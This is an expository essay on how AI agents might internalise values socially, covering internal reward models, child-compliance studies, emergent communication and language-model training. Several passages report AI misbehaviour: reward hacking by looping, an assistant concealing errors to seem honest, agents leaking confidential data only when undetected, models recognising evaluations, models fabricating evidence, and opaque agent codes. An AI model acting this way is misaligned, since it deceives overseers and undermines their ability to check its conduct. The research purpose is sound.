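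*Action, Outcome, and Value* (Cushman, 2013) bases a theory of moral judgment on this division between values people derive from a causal model and those that past experience attaches directly to actions. In a related experiment, Cushman and his colleagues asked people to pretend to hurt someone, for example by firing a fake gun. The participants had a bodily stress response even though they knew that no harm would follow. Rats show the same division. After brief training, they stop pressing a lever for food once experimenters have made the food unpleasant, but after long training they often keep pressing.

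If the norm has changed the reward itself, a leak lowers the assistant's reward by 3 points whether or not anyone rebukes it. Its estimate of the reward for sharing therefore doesn't recover after unobserved leaks. The assistant also has a motive to find new ways of keeping contracts private, which a habit wouldn't give it. But it will still send a contract if sending it is worth more than 3 points.

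A real learner may combine these. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan suggest that an agent could infer what a norm requires by reasoning and still acquire its motive to comply through simple reward learning. Brain studies don't separate the possibilities well. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* (FeldmanHall, Son and Heffner, 2018) reviews evidence that following norms such as fairness and cooperation involves brain regions that process reward. Those regions would be involved whether people had internalised the norms or were looking forward to approval.

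### A learner that builds its own reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built an agent that turns a caregiver's approval into a reward of its own. Its utility is

U = R_e + P·R_s + (1 − P)·R_i

Here R_e is the reward from the environment, R_s is the social reward from the caregiver, and R_i is a reward the agent generates internally. P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 when absent, so the internal reward replaces the social one when the caregiver leaves.

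The agent lives on a 5 × 5 grid containing one green square and three obstacles, all placed at random. It can turn on the spot without penalty, but it loses 0.045 points each time it moves forward. The environment gives it no other reward. In the first phase, which Rong and Kleiman-Weiner call socialization, the caregiver gives it 0.4 points whenever it reaches the green square. In the second, autonomous phase, the caregiver is absent.

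A trip of four forward moves loses the agent 0.18 points. The caregiver's reward more than makes up for this, leaving the agent 0.22 points ahead. Without that reward, an ordinary learner does better by staying put. When the caregiver left after 6,000 episodes, the ordinary learner's performance quickly fell to zero.

The other agent has an extra neural network, the internalised social reward model. During socialization, this network learns to predict how much reward the caregiver will give, based on the agent's situation and action. Once the caregiver leaves, the prediction serves as R_i. If the network has learned well, reaching the green square is again worth about 0.4 points, which makes the trip worthwhile. This agent continued to reach the green square as often as one whose caregiver had stayed.

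Good habits alone might have had the same effect on those grids. To test whether the internal reward adds anything, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner socialised agents on grids with one obstacle and then moved them to grids with five. One group stopped learning after socialisation and had only its habits. Another kept learning from the internal reward, and a third from the caregiver's true reward. The frozen agents had some success. The agents with the internal reward scored significantly higher, and were statistically indistinguishable from those that still had the caregiver's reward.

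Recognising success is easier than achieving it, which may explain the difference. With five obstacles, the agent has to find a new route, but arriving at the green square looks much the same. An agent that can still recognise arrival can practise until it finds a route. Likewise, an assistant that cares about preventing leaks could learn to use an unfamiliar file-sharing program safely, whereas one with only a habit of declining emailed requests might not.

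The internal model also learned a reward for helping. In another set of grids, a boulder blocked a second player's path to the green square, and the agent had to carry it out of the way. The caregiver rewarded the agent when the other player reached the square. After the caregiver left, the ordinary learner stopped helping, but the agent with the internal model kept helping in new grids, even though its only reward for doing so came from that model.

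By the definition used here, this looks like a simple value, because it guides the agent's choices when nobody is watching and its content came from the caregiver. But it depends heavily on P. The internal model trains only on rewards the caregiver gave, so the lack of rewards after the caregiver leaves doesn't lower its estimate of the green square's worth. If the model had kept training on zero rewards, it would have unlearned the goal as the ordinary agent did. The designers built in that switch, along with the agent's drive for approval. And because the internal reward is off while a caregiver is present, a new caregiver with different tastes could redirect the agent without interference from the goal it had already internalised.

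### When the inner reward is wrong

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner then trained the internal model on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent's internal rewards rose while the number of green squares it reached fell. The agent had learned to move in loops, an example of reward hacking, in which a learner increases its reward without achieving what its teacher wanted.

In a hypothetical case, if the model mistakenly predicted 0.1 points for turning on the spot, an agent that spent all 20 steps of an episode turning would collect 2 points. It would rarely get as much by looking for green squares. The error could be harmless while the caregiver was present, because the agent wasn't using the internal reward then. Once the agent was on its own, it would practise whatever the model overvalued.

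The model's error fell tenfold with each doubling of the number of rewards it was trained on. If that pattern held throughout, training on a twelfth of the data would make the error almost 4,000 times as large. Few human communities could supply feedback on that scale, but the result suggests that social training can end too early. An agent whose training stops too soon may pursue the wrong goal with great persistence.

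Rong and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that a learner is ready for independence when the improvement from another round of feedback would not justify providing it. They admit that a learner can hardly judge this, because it doesn't know what it will face later. A culture might settle on a suitable length of childhood over many generations, but the designer of an artificial agent would have to estimate the equivalent period.

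More feedback doesn't help if the agent misreads it. A caregiver watching the helping task might praise the agent for moving the boulder, since its part is then over. An agent that took the praise literally would learn that moving boulders is good in itself, and might move them in grids where they block nobody. To internalise the right value, the agent therefore has to make some of the inferences that people expect when they use rewards as messages.

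### Willing and reluctant compliance in children

The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska and her colleagues observed mothers asking young children either to put away a pile of toys or to leave some attractive toys alone, and distinguished two kinds of compliance. In committed compliance, the child takes up the request eagerly and carries on without reminders. In situational compliance, the child cooperates but needs constant prompting. Kochanska, Coy and Murray followed about a hundred children from 14 to 45 months of age and reported in 2001 that those who showed more committed compliance were also more likely to keep to their mother's rules when left alone. Situational compliance didn't predict this.

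A child who obeys only when prompted resembles the assistant that reacts to expected sanctions, and a child who complies willingly resembles the agent with an internal reward. The parallel is loose, because researchers observe committed compliance while the mother is in the room, so it suggests that internalisation may be under way but does not prove it. Temperament matters too, since fearful children showed more committed compliance when the task was to leave the toys alone. In a later study, Kochanska found that boys who had complied willingly as toddlers tended, at age four or five, to see themselves as good, and that this self-image helped account for their good conduct when alone.

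Psychologists have long thought that parents' methods affect whether children reach this stage. Hoffman and Saltzstein (1967) compared assertion of power, such as threats and physical punishment, with explanations of how the child's behaviour affects other people. Among middle-class American children of about twelve, those whose mothers explained more had stronger consciences by several measures, and those whose mothers relied on power had weaker ones. There was little such pattern among working-class children. These are correlations, and the cause may run the other way, since a child's defiance may lead even a patient parent to use threats.

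Hoffman argued that a parent needs to apply enough pressure to get the child's attention, but that too much makes the child think about the parent's anger instead of the person who got hurt. According to Grusec and Goodnow (1994), the child first has to understand the parent's message and then has to accept it. Explanation helps with understanding. Force may show that the parent is serious, but it can also make the child less willing to accept the message.

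Freedman (1965) forbade schoolboys to play with an attractive toy robot, threatening some mildly and others severely. Both threats worked at the time. Weeks later, when another experimenter let the boys play with whatever they liked, those who had received the mild threat were much more likely to leave the robot alone. A common interpretation is that the severely threatened boys could explain their restraint by the threat, while the others concluded that they didn't much want the toy.

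Rewards can backfire in a similar way. In an experiment published in 2008, Warneken and Tomasello gave 20-month-old toddlers several chances to help an adult, for instance by handing back something the adult had dropped. Some toddlers received a small toy each time they helped, some received praise, and the rest received nothing. In a second phase, when nobody received anything, the toddlers who had been given toys helped roughly half the time, while those in the other two groups helped more than 80% of the time. The toys had apparently weakened the toddlers' existing willingness to help. The experiment included only 36 children, though, and some of those given toys may simply have been disappointed when the toys stopped.

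Neither result fits Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's model. In their agent, a larger reward for helping produces a larger internal reward for helping, and a harsher penalty would produce a stronger internal aversion. Freedman's boys and the toddlers seem to have drawn conclusions about why they were acting as they did. A learner that did the same might conclude from a toy that it had helped in order to get the toy, and from praise that it had done something good. Designers who wanted this would need to give the agent some model of its own motives and be careful about offering it rewards for things it already did willingly.

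### Why a capacity to internalise might evolve

Internalising a norm seems to put people at a disadvantage, because it makes them pass up gains that nobody would punish them for taking. Carruthers answered that others would probably have caught or distrusted a person who complied only out of calculation. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner give another reason. Nobody can plan far enough ahead to work out from scratch which habits will benefit them over a lifetime, so it is more efficient to start valuing the goals that earlier generations have already settled on.

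In 2017, Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson tested the idea with simulations. Their simulated people decide whether to join in collective work and whether to punish those who don't. Each tries to maximise a mixture of material gain and the satisfaction of following the norm. The weight on that satisfaction is an inherited trait that starts at zero.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, joining in reduces a person's material gain by 1 point and brings her 4 points of satisfaction. If she gives weight *w* to satisfaction and 1 − *w* to material gain, she joins in when 4*w* is greater than 1 − *w*, that is, when *w* is above 0.2. Someone with a weight of 0.1 joins in only if she expects punishment for staying away.

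The capacity to internalise norms evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when the norm was to punish free riders than when it was only to join in. This makes sense because where many people punish, somebody who joins in without calculating avoids penalties and gives up little compared with her neighbours. Most of the simulated people ended up giving norms an intermediate weight. Some runs also produced a few "oversocialized" people, who made extreme sacrifices no matter how much they lost, and a few "undersocialized" people, whom norms didn't affect.

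So even if a process favours internalisation, people may still vary considerably in how much they internalise norms, and a few may not internalise them at all. The simulations also assume that the norm benefits the group. Once people are able to internalise norms, punishment could also help them internalise a pointless or harmful custom, by Boyd and Richerson's argument about enforcement.

### Two routes to pride in a virtue

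Kochanska found that some children behave well partly because they see themselves as good, and Byrnes hopes to produce something similar in an AI. Approval Reward responds to imagined approval as well as real approval, so a learner can come to take pride in being a certain kind of agent, even without an audience. Byrnes describes two ways this might happen, using the example of a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur.

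On the person-first route, the man's friends or favourite celebrities admire wine connoisseurs, so he becomes one to win their approval, real or imagined. On the desire-first route, he already loves wine, so he warms to other people who love it, and imagining their opinion of him makes him proud of his expertise. Byrnes is less sure how this second route works, but he suspects that thoughts about one's own pleasure partly mix with thoughts about other people's feelings.

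For an AI, he prefers the desire-first route. Programmers could build in a strong dislike of being confused and a delight in understanding. The agent would then admire people who make things clear, and might come to take pride in being honest and clear itself. The dislike of confusion would not be a safeguard on its own, because any capable agent wants to avoid being confused, even one that is happy to confuse others. It would help only if it developed into pride in how the agent treats people.

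The person-first route would let designers choose whose approval the agent wants, but not what it learns to do for that approval. Suppose a manager praises 100 of the assistant's reports. All 100 sounded honest, but in 20 of them the assistant had left out a mistake that the manager didn't notice. Sounding honest therefore predicts her praise better than being honest does. Byrnes worries that seeming honest is easier to learn because a person's immediate reaction depends on how the agent comes across. One remedy would be to stop this learning after the agent had discovered honest ways to win approval and before it discovered dishonest ones, but he doubts that the honest ways would come first.

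He also wavers on whether human honesty depends on a fear of getting caught. When he is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed. If that fear were the whole explanation, a very powerful AI certain it would escape detection would have no reason to be honest. But he notices that he dreads being caught in a lie even when the listener wouldn't mind, and that he hardly minds annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. This suggests pride matters more to him than other people's displeasure. One man's introspection is weak evidence, and he concludes only that such motives can survive a great imbalance of power, not that they arise automatically.

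*Norms at a Price* (2026) contains a similar warning that training which rewards apparent compliance produces better appearances. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė and colleagues, 2026) develops the argument step by step, also using an email agent with a duty of confidentiality. When training detects every disclosure, an agent that never discloses and one that discloses only when it won't be detected earn the same reward. When training misses a disclosure that closes a stalled deal, the second agent earns more. If 10 out of 100 deals could close only through an undetected disclosure, and each was worth 5 points, the second agent would finish 50 points ahead.

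Baum and colleagues add that a reward can teach a norm only as a penalty, which a big enough gain will outweigh even if the agent is certain to be caught. The internalised social reward model answers only half of this objection. An assistant with such a model would penalise itself 3 points for a leak that nobody saw, but it would still leak a contract if it gained 5 points by doing so. Baum and colleagues argue that training favours selective cheating, but they don't claim that every trained agent will cheat this way. An agent may never learn to tell which disclosures will go unnoticed, or may find it simpler to refuse them all.

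### Telling internalisation from compliance

The obvious test of whether an agent has internalised a value is to compare how it behaves when it is watched with how it behaves when it isn't. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes training AI systems on an invented worldview called Simulation Theology and lists five measurable signs that a system has internalised it. One is that deception and harmful action remain rare whether or not there are cues that somebody is observing. The system's own statements of belief don't count, because it can learn the vocabulary without adopting the aims.

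This test works well for the agent on the grid because the experimenter controls P and the agent cannot suspect a trick. A language model might suspect one, and Baum and colleagues argue that a model which behaves well when it seems to be unobserved may have recognised the test, so no behavioural evaluation can prove that it would comply unobserved. They are right about proof, but good conduct across many varied and well-disguised checks would still be some evidence. Several other tests don't require the agent to believe that it is alone.

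One test is to increase the reward for breaking a norm. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests measuring intrinsic motivation by how sensitive a person's compliance is to outside rewards. The measure seems to work on people. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes an experiment in which people who valued honesty highly hardly responded to how much they would lose by telling the truth. A tester could offer the office assistant increasingly valuable deals that each required disclosing a contract, and record the offer at which it gave in.

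Refusing every deal could also be a habit, so the tester should include a case where disclosure is right. Baum and colleagues point out that under a duty of confidentiality, closing a deal doesn't count as a reason to disclose, but the duty may give way to preventing serious harm. Suppose the assistant finds a message in which someone threatens a colleague's safety. If it refuses to pass on both the contract and the threat, it may only have a habit of refusing. If it discloses the contract for a large enough deal, it is weighing confidentiality against the size of the deal. If it withholds the contract however large the deal but reports the threat, it is behaving as one would expect of an agent that had understood the norm and made it its own.

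The grid with five obstacles suggests a way to tell a habit from an internal reward. The tester withholds all approval and changes the agent's surroundings so that its usual behaviour no longer protects the value. For instance, the firm might install an email program that attaches the latest contract to every reply. An assistant with only a habit of declining requests would keep leaking contracts. One whose internal reward penalised leaks should learn to remove the attachment, even though nobody had ever praised it for doing so.

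Testing Byrnes's worry requires cases in which being honest and seeming honest lead to different actions. The tester could let the assistant discover an error in a report that its manager has already praised, with no sign that anyone else will find it. Admitting the error would make the assistant look worse. An agent that had learned only to make a good impression would have good reason to keep quiet, although a very shrewd one might confess to build a reputation for candour. Repeating the test with managers who dislike admissions of error would help rule out that motive.

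Another sign that an agent holds a value is how it responds to other people's conduct. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes an intrinsically motivated person as wanting others to comply as well. If the assistant objected when another agent was about to leak a contract, even though objecting would delay its own work and bring no thanks, that would suggest it cared about protecting the contract and not only about its own record. But objecting can also be a habit. Köster and colleagues' berry-eating agents learned to punish others because doing so earned them points.

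The most direct approach is to intervene inside the agent. In a learner like Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's, an experimenter could replace the internal reward model with one from an agent whose caregiver had rewarded reaching a blue square. If the agent then learned to go to blue squares with no caregiver present, the internal reward must have been directing its behaviour. A language model has no separate part that an experimenter could replace so cleanly. *A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes a rougher version, in which the experimenter uses further training to strengthen or weaken the belief in question and checks whether the model's choices change to match.

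## Communication that agents develop among themselves

A curt reply works as a rebuke only if the agent that receives it recognizes it as curt. The office assistant can do this because it and its colleagues share English. Two artificial agents without a common language would have to develop one before either could warn, advise or rebuke the other. Researchers use the term "emergent communication" when agents develop the meanings of their signals by using them together, with none supplied beforehand.

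### Two equally good codes

The standard model is a signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. Suppose a filing agent can see whether a document is confidential or public. A mailing agent can't see this, but has to hold the document or send it out. The filing agent attaches a tag, A or B, and both agents earn a point if the mailing agent holds a confidential document or sends a public one. Two codes would work perfectly:

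| | Confidential document | Public document |
|---|---|---|
| A means "hold" | Tag A, hold | Tag B, send |
| B means "hold" | Tag B, hold | Tag A, send |

The two codes are equally good, so whichever one the agents settle on is a convention. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) showed how very simple learners can settle on one. Agents make each choice by drawing a ball from an urn. The filing agent has an urn for each kind of document, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The mailing agent has an urn for each tag, which starts with one ball marked "hold" and one marked "send". Each agent then returns its ball to the urn and, after a success, adds another of the same kind.

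Suppose the first document is confidential, and the agents happen to draw A and "hold". The next confidential document will get tag A with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the mailing agent will hold a document tagged A with probability 2/3. Tag A on a public document now succeeds only a third of the time, while tag B still succeeds half the time. Tag B is therefore more likely to be reinforced for public documents, which moves the agents further towards the code in which A means "hold". If their first success had involved tag B, they would probably have ended up with the opposite code.

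Argiento and colleagues proved that agents who learn this way approach perfect coordination in the long run, but the result depends on the game being so small. *How signaling conventions are established* (2021) states the result for two equally likely situations, and Barrett (2006) showed that learners can get stuck when there are more than two situations.

For example, suppose there are also internal documents, which the mailing agent should share only within the firm, and a third tag, C. The filing agent might put tag A on both confidential and internal documents, and use B and C interchangeably for public ones. The mailing agent has to guess what to do with documents tagged A. If the three kinds of document are equally common, it handles two-thirds of them correctly. Neither agent can fix this alone, because if the filing agent started putting C on internal documents, the mailing agent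 would send them out. Barrett found that such outcomes are more likely when some situations are more common than others, and less likely when failures also count against the choices that led to them.

### Codes that work without resembling language

In the 2010s, researchers replaced the urns with neural networks, which could handle many more objects and longer messages. Some reported that their agents had developed something like human language. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents could do very well at a communication task without developing such a language.

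One of their agents saw an object with a colour, a shape and a style, each with four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other had to find out two of these properties by asking questions over two rounds. When both agents had 64 symbols available, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave each object its own pairs of symbols. The agents got every training object right but only 25.6% of the objects they hadn't seen, because they had no symbol for a property such as "red" that they could reuse to describe a new object.

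Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and 12 answer symbols raised the score on new objects to only 38.5%. Kottur and colleagues then limited the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, so that a symbol couldn't mean one thing in the first round and another in the second. The agents developed consistent symbols for individual properties and got 74.4% of new objects right.

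Human languages also tend to have short words for common things. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, found the opposite in neural networks. A speaker had to identify 1,000 items to a listener in messages of up to 30 symbols. Some items came up far more often than others, and the most common got the longest messages. With an alphabet of 40 symbols, the average message was 29.4 symbols long, compared with 3.7 letters for common English words.

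Long messages were easier for the listener to tell apart and took the speaker no extra effort to produce. When Chaabouni and colleagues added a penalty for length, the average length fell to 7.2 and common items got shorter messages, but fewer pairs learned to communicate successfully. People get tired of talking, and this apparently does a lot to shape their languages. Designers who want agents to communicate as people do may have to build in some equivalent of that fatigue.

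Teaching newcomers is another source of regularity. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, first confirmed that new listeners learn a code much faster when one symbol always stands for the colour and the other for the shape than when the same messages are assigned to objects at random. They then trained some speakers with the same listener throughout, and others with a listener that was replaced by an untrained one 50 times.

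Speakers with changing listeners and speakers with a single listener both reached about 97% success, but their codes differed in regularity. Li and Bowling measured regularity by how closely similarities between messages matched similarities between objects, with 1 as a perfect score. The score rose to 0.59 with changing listeners and fell to 0.51 with a single listener. The gap is modest, but it is an average over 1,000 runs of each kind.

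A larger audience didn't help. With ten listeners replaced at staggered times, the score was only about 0.56, and it returned to 0.59 when all ten were replaced at once. When most listeners have already learned the code, the speaker is under little pressure to make it easier. If the same is true of norms, an office that takes on one newcomer at a time might keep complicated exceptions that an office with high turnover would have to simplify.

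### Language models that invent codes

Agents built on language models start with English and a great deal of knowledge about codes, so they don't need thousands of training rounds. They can still fail to agree on a code. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents play a signalling game with eight objects for 200 rounds. The receiver chose among four candidates, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

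When 25 different messages were available, agents that kept a private notebook got 87% right in the last 50 rounds, compared with 75% for agents that saw only the last 20 rounds. With exactly eight messages, one for each object, both kinds averaged 54%. If the sender used one message for two objects early on, the mistake usually lasted, because there were no spare messages with which to fix it easily. Some senders with notebooks also kept changing what a message stood for, which made the receiver's experience useless. Most of these codes were lists of memorised messages, as in Kottur and colleagues' experiment with large vocabularies. The experiment tested only one model, with as few as three runs per condition, so the exact figures are uncertain.

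Stronger models working on a harder task developed more systematic codes. In *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026), one agent observed a sick, cube-shaped alien and another had the list of treatments. Each character they sent used up one second of a fixed time limit. With 2,000 seconds, the agents wrote ordinary English and succeeded 92% of the time. When the limit was 150 seconds, they needed shorter messages, and one Claude Opus 4.7 agent wrote "TONE6lg12 bell-ring" for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left.

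These codes had parts that the agents could recombine, and the agents could sometimes use and understand new combinations. But most attempts under the tight length limit failed, and the codes emerged only when the agents could discuss their performance between rounds with no limit on length. They could therefore agree on a code through discussion, whereas agents in Lewis's game have only the signals.

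Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen up to ten rounds of messages and actions but none of the discussion. Newcomers did better on average when they had seen more rounds, but some codes were much easier to learn than others. With one GPT-5.4 code, the success rate rose from 85% for the original pair to 97% for the new pair, while with one Opus 4.7 code it fell from 94% to 55%. Newcomers also asked what symbols meant, with messages such as "P7?", without being told to. Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, never developed a code of its own but learned some of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

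A group of agents can develop a practice that later members learn from use alone, even members that couldn't have invented it. Socially acquired values would require this, among other things. The codes these agents developed were also hard to read, even though the agents had no reason to hide anything, which makes it difficult for people to know what the agents are doing.

### Messages that vary with the situation but change nothing

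If the mailing agent learns to read the documents itself, the filing agent may continue to put tag A on confidential ones, and the mailing agent will continue to hold them. An observer would see that the tags perfectly match both the documents and the mailing agent's actions, but removing the tags would not change those actions.

*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two conditions that researchers often conflate. Positive signalling means that a message varies with what the sender has observed or is about to do. Positive listening means that the message changes what the receiver does. The useless tags show only positive signalling.

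Lowe and colleagues produced a case of this in trained agents. Two agents exchanged messages and then each chose an action. Their rewards depended on both choices, and the possible rewards, which both agents could see, changed randomly every round. Each agent's messages came to predict its own next action well, so the agents appeared to be announcing their intentions. In the smallest games, they scored 0.20 on a measure of how much a message reveals about the sender's next action, where 0 means it reveals nothing.

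The researchers then trained new agents and replaced every message with a random one before the other agent saw it. The messages that the agents tried to send still scored 0.20, so usefulness couldn't have been what made them informative. Each agent's actions and messages came from the same layers of its neural network, which made the messages tend to vary with the actions. When the researchers used separate networks for actions and messages, the score fell to 0.03. The receivers had little use for the messages anyway, since they could predict each other's actions about as well from the rewards on offer.

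Lowe and colleagues recommend testing whether a receiver is listening by changing the message, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the receiver becomes more or less likely to take each action. In their experiments, changing the message had practically no effect in about 89% of the smallest games and almost all of the largest.

The same problem has returned with language models that send each other internal numerical states instead of text. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) reports that such messages raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-4B, on a mathematics test by 15 points. But 8.33 of those points remained when the model received a message about a different problem, so over half the gain did not depend on information about the problem being solved. According to *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), the content matters a lot when the receiver needs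 information that only the sender has, and little or not at all otherwise.

Even a message that affects behavior may mean different things to the two agents. The agents in *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) lived in separate environments and shared little besides the signals and a reward. They learned to coordinate without interpreting the signals in the same way. In an office, one agent might use a tag to mean "secret" while the other took it to mean "from the legal department". The difference would cause no trouble until the legal department produced a document that wasn't secret, such as a press release.

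### What communication could add to values

These experiments show agents developing shared meanings, but not values. In most of them, the designers chose what the agents would be rewarded for, and this never changed. The filing agent learned to use tag A for confidential documents, but it didn't come to care about confidentiality. If the designers started rewarding leaks, it could use the same tags to help its partner leak more efficiently.

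Shared meanings could still help agents acquire values. A group can more easily enforce a norm consistently if its members share a signal that someone has broken it. Communication can also extend a norm to cases that nobody has seen. For example, a colleague could tell the office assistant in one sentence that the salary list is private too.

Agents could develop their own signals of disapproval. If members of a group used tag B shortly before they stopped cooperating with someone, a learner might come to avoid whatever provoked tag B. The tag would then discourage behavior as a curt reply does, even though no programmer had assigned it a penalty. The learner would still need a built-in reason to mind when cooperation stopped.

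Communication doesn't reliably make agents more cooperative. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) tested language models in strategic games with and without messages, and limited some of the messages to numbers. The effect on cooperation varied by model, and structured messages tended to reduce cooperation between agents that had been given selfish personalities.

### Rewarding agents for influencing others

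A designer could also give agents a social motive for communicating. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded agents for changing what others did:

reward = α × (reward from the environment) + β × (influence on others)

Here α and β set the weight of each part. To calculate influence, an agent compares what another agent is likely to do after the message it actually sent with what that agent would do on average over the messages it could have sent. Suppose a partner would clean a polluted river with probability 0.5 on average, but with probability 0.9 after this message. The influence is then

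0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

It would be 0 if the message made no difference. It would again be 0.37 if the message lowered the probability of cleaning to 0.1, so the formula rewards any reaction, good or bad.

Jaques and colleagues tried this in two games in which greed benefits the individual agent but cooperation benefits the group. In a version without messages, one agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so the others could infer from its movements that there was an apple outside their view. In the version with messages, the influence reward applied only to the choice of messages, and agents chose their actions for the environment's rewards alone. For most of training, groups with the influence reward earned more than groups without it. In one game, the best results came from training the messages on influence alone.

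Jaques and colleagues argue that this indiscriminate motive produces helpful messages because listeners are free to ignore them. An agent that acts only for its own reward will respond to messages only if they help it, so a speaker that wants a response has to be useful. The results fit this account. The agents most influenced by messages also tended to earn the most, with correlations of 0.67 in one game and 0.34 in the other. Influence was also intermittent, rising above its average level less than 10% of the time.

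This protection depends on agents meeting repeatedly, so that listeners can learn to ignore an agent that lies. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail in one-off encounters. It may also fail when listeners can't check what they hear. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewarded models both for working out who was the impostor in a group and for messages that helped others do so. The models became much better at the game, but they often made up evidence to get the impostor voted out. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewards understanding others and influencing them separately, because a player can do either without the other.

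Influence is an innate drive in the sense used earlier. Like the drives Byrnes proposes, it depends on other agents, but it responds to what they do rather than how they feel. An assistant with only this drive would have a reason to learn what its colleagues pay attention to, but not to care if they ended up worse off.

### From other people's words to an agent's own goals

A more ambitious proposal draws on the work of Lev Vygotsky, a Soviet psychologist who studied how children's thinking develops out of their dealings with others. In his account, a caregiver helps a child with a hard task by encouraging it, directing its attention and suggesting what to do next. The child later says such things aloud to itself, and eventually only in its head. *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2022) argues that artificial agents should develop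 similarly. Autotelic agents set their own goals.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) uses an agent called IMAGINE as its main example. IMAGINE explores a simulated world while a social partner describes what it has done. From these descriptions, it learns to recognise when a sentence has become true, so it can use the sentence as a goal and reward itself for achieving it. It can also recombine sentences into goals its partner never mentioned, an ability the paper emphasises. For example, if it has heard about grasping a blue object and moving a green one, it can set itself the goal of grasping a green one.

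Colas and colleagues point out that learning from a partner's descriptions also passes on a culture's biases. The descriptions concern certain objects and properties, and the agent builds its own goals from the same categories. An agent whose partner always mentioned colour and never weight would set itself goals about colour.

Colas and colleagues suggest that agents could learn much more about human norms and values from language models, which have absorbed a great deal of human culture, including its prejudices and falsehoods. They therefore want agents to be able to use their own experience to test and revise what they learn, as children learn to think for themselves. Experience would help agents check factual claims, such as where people keep knives, but it is less clear what experiment would show an agent that a prejudice was unjust.

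*Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (2026) models inner speech more directly. Its agent turns what it observes into a representation of inner speech, then chooses an action based on both the observation and the inner speech. Lowe and colleagues' question applies here too, since the agent's inner speech might vary with its actions without guiding them. An experimenter could test this by changing the inner speech and seeing whether the action changes.

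IMAGINE comes closer to acquiring values than any agent in a signalling game, because the content of its goals comes partly from a tutor's words and it generates its own rewards for reaching them. But it takes up goals such as grasping the green object for practice, then drops them, and has no lasting preference for the outcomes. The tutor only describes what happened, without expressing approval, and the designers built in the agent's tendency to set goals and learn from them.

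An agent might acquire a value through a tutor's approval. The tutor could describe everything the agent did but praise only some actions, such as leaving another agent's belongings alone. The agent could learn to predict this praise, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's agent did. The experimenter would then remove the tutor and put the agent among unfamiliar objects. If the agent set itself new goals that protected other agents' belongings, and kept to them even when other goals would have taught it more, it would have learned a value from someone else and could express it in ways the tutor had never described.

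## Whether language models already learn values socially

Language models start with an enormous amount of human writing, full of people praising, scolding, obeying and making excuses, while most of the learners described so far started with little more than a way of registering reward. People use the word "socialisation" for several different processes in these models, and only some of them change the model itself, so it is too early to conclude from the writing alone that a model has already had an upbringing.

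### Reading, being rated and meeting others

Developers first train a model to predict text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that the actual next word becomes more probable.

Suppose the training text contains many exchanges in which an outsider asks for a draft contract, and the employee refuses in 70% of them. Training usually penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A model that puts the chance of refusal at 70% has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that puts it at 99% has an average of 1.39. Training therefore favours the model that refuses 70% of the time, because it matches how people in the text behave, including those who leak the contract.

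Developers then train the model on feedback about its replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate or compare the replies, and training makes the kinds they rate well more likely. This resembles social reward, though the ratings may not reflect the raters' own values. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, point out that raters can work less like voters than like jurors, who apply the law whatever they think of it. A company can give its raters a detailed rubric and ask them to answer on its behalf. A rater who saw no harm in sharing a contract would still mark down a reply that shared one if the rubric required it. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model gives the feedback, using principles that the developer has written.

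After release, the model interacts with users and other agents. Their reactions enter its context, the text it takes as input when it replies. This can change its behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. The effect ends with the conversation unless the software saves notes in a memory file and loads them next time.

| Process | What the model learns | Do the weights change? | Where the feedback comes from |
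|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | What people tend to write in each situation | Yes | The words that actually came next |
| Training on approval | Which replies get good ratings | Yes | Raters or another model, often following the developer's instructions |
| Interaction after release | What this conversation or memory file contains | No, unless a developer later trains on the record | Users and other agents |

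None of these processes quite fits the definition of acquiring values socially. When a model learns to predict text, the content comes from other people, but nobody is reacting to the model. Approval training does involve reactions to the model's conduct, but the developer decides much of what earns approval. No rubric covers every case, so raters presumably fill some gaps with their own habits, and to that extent the training is social. Interaction after release is fully social, but it leaves the underlying model unchanged.

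### Behaviour as completing a pattern

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, take the comparison between people and language models further. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, they set out a formal theory in which a person has something like a language model in the brain and acts by working out what someone like them does in a situation like this one.

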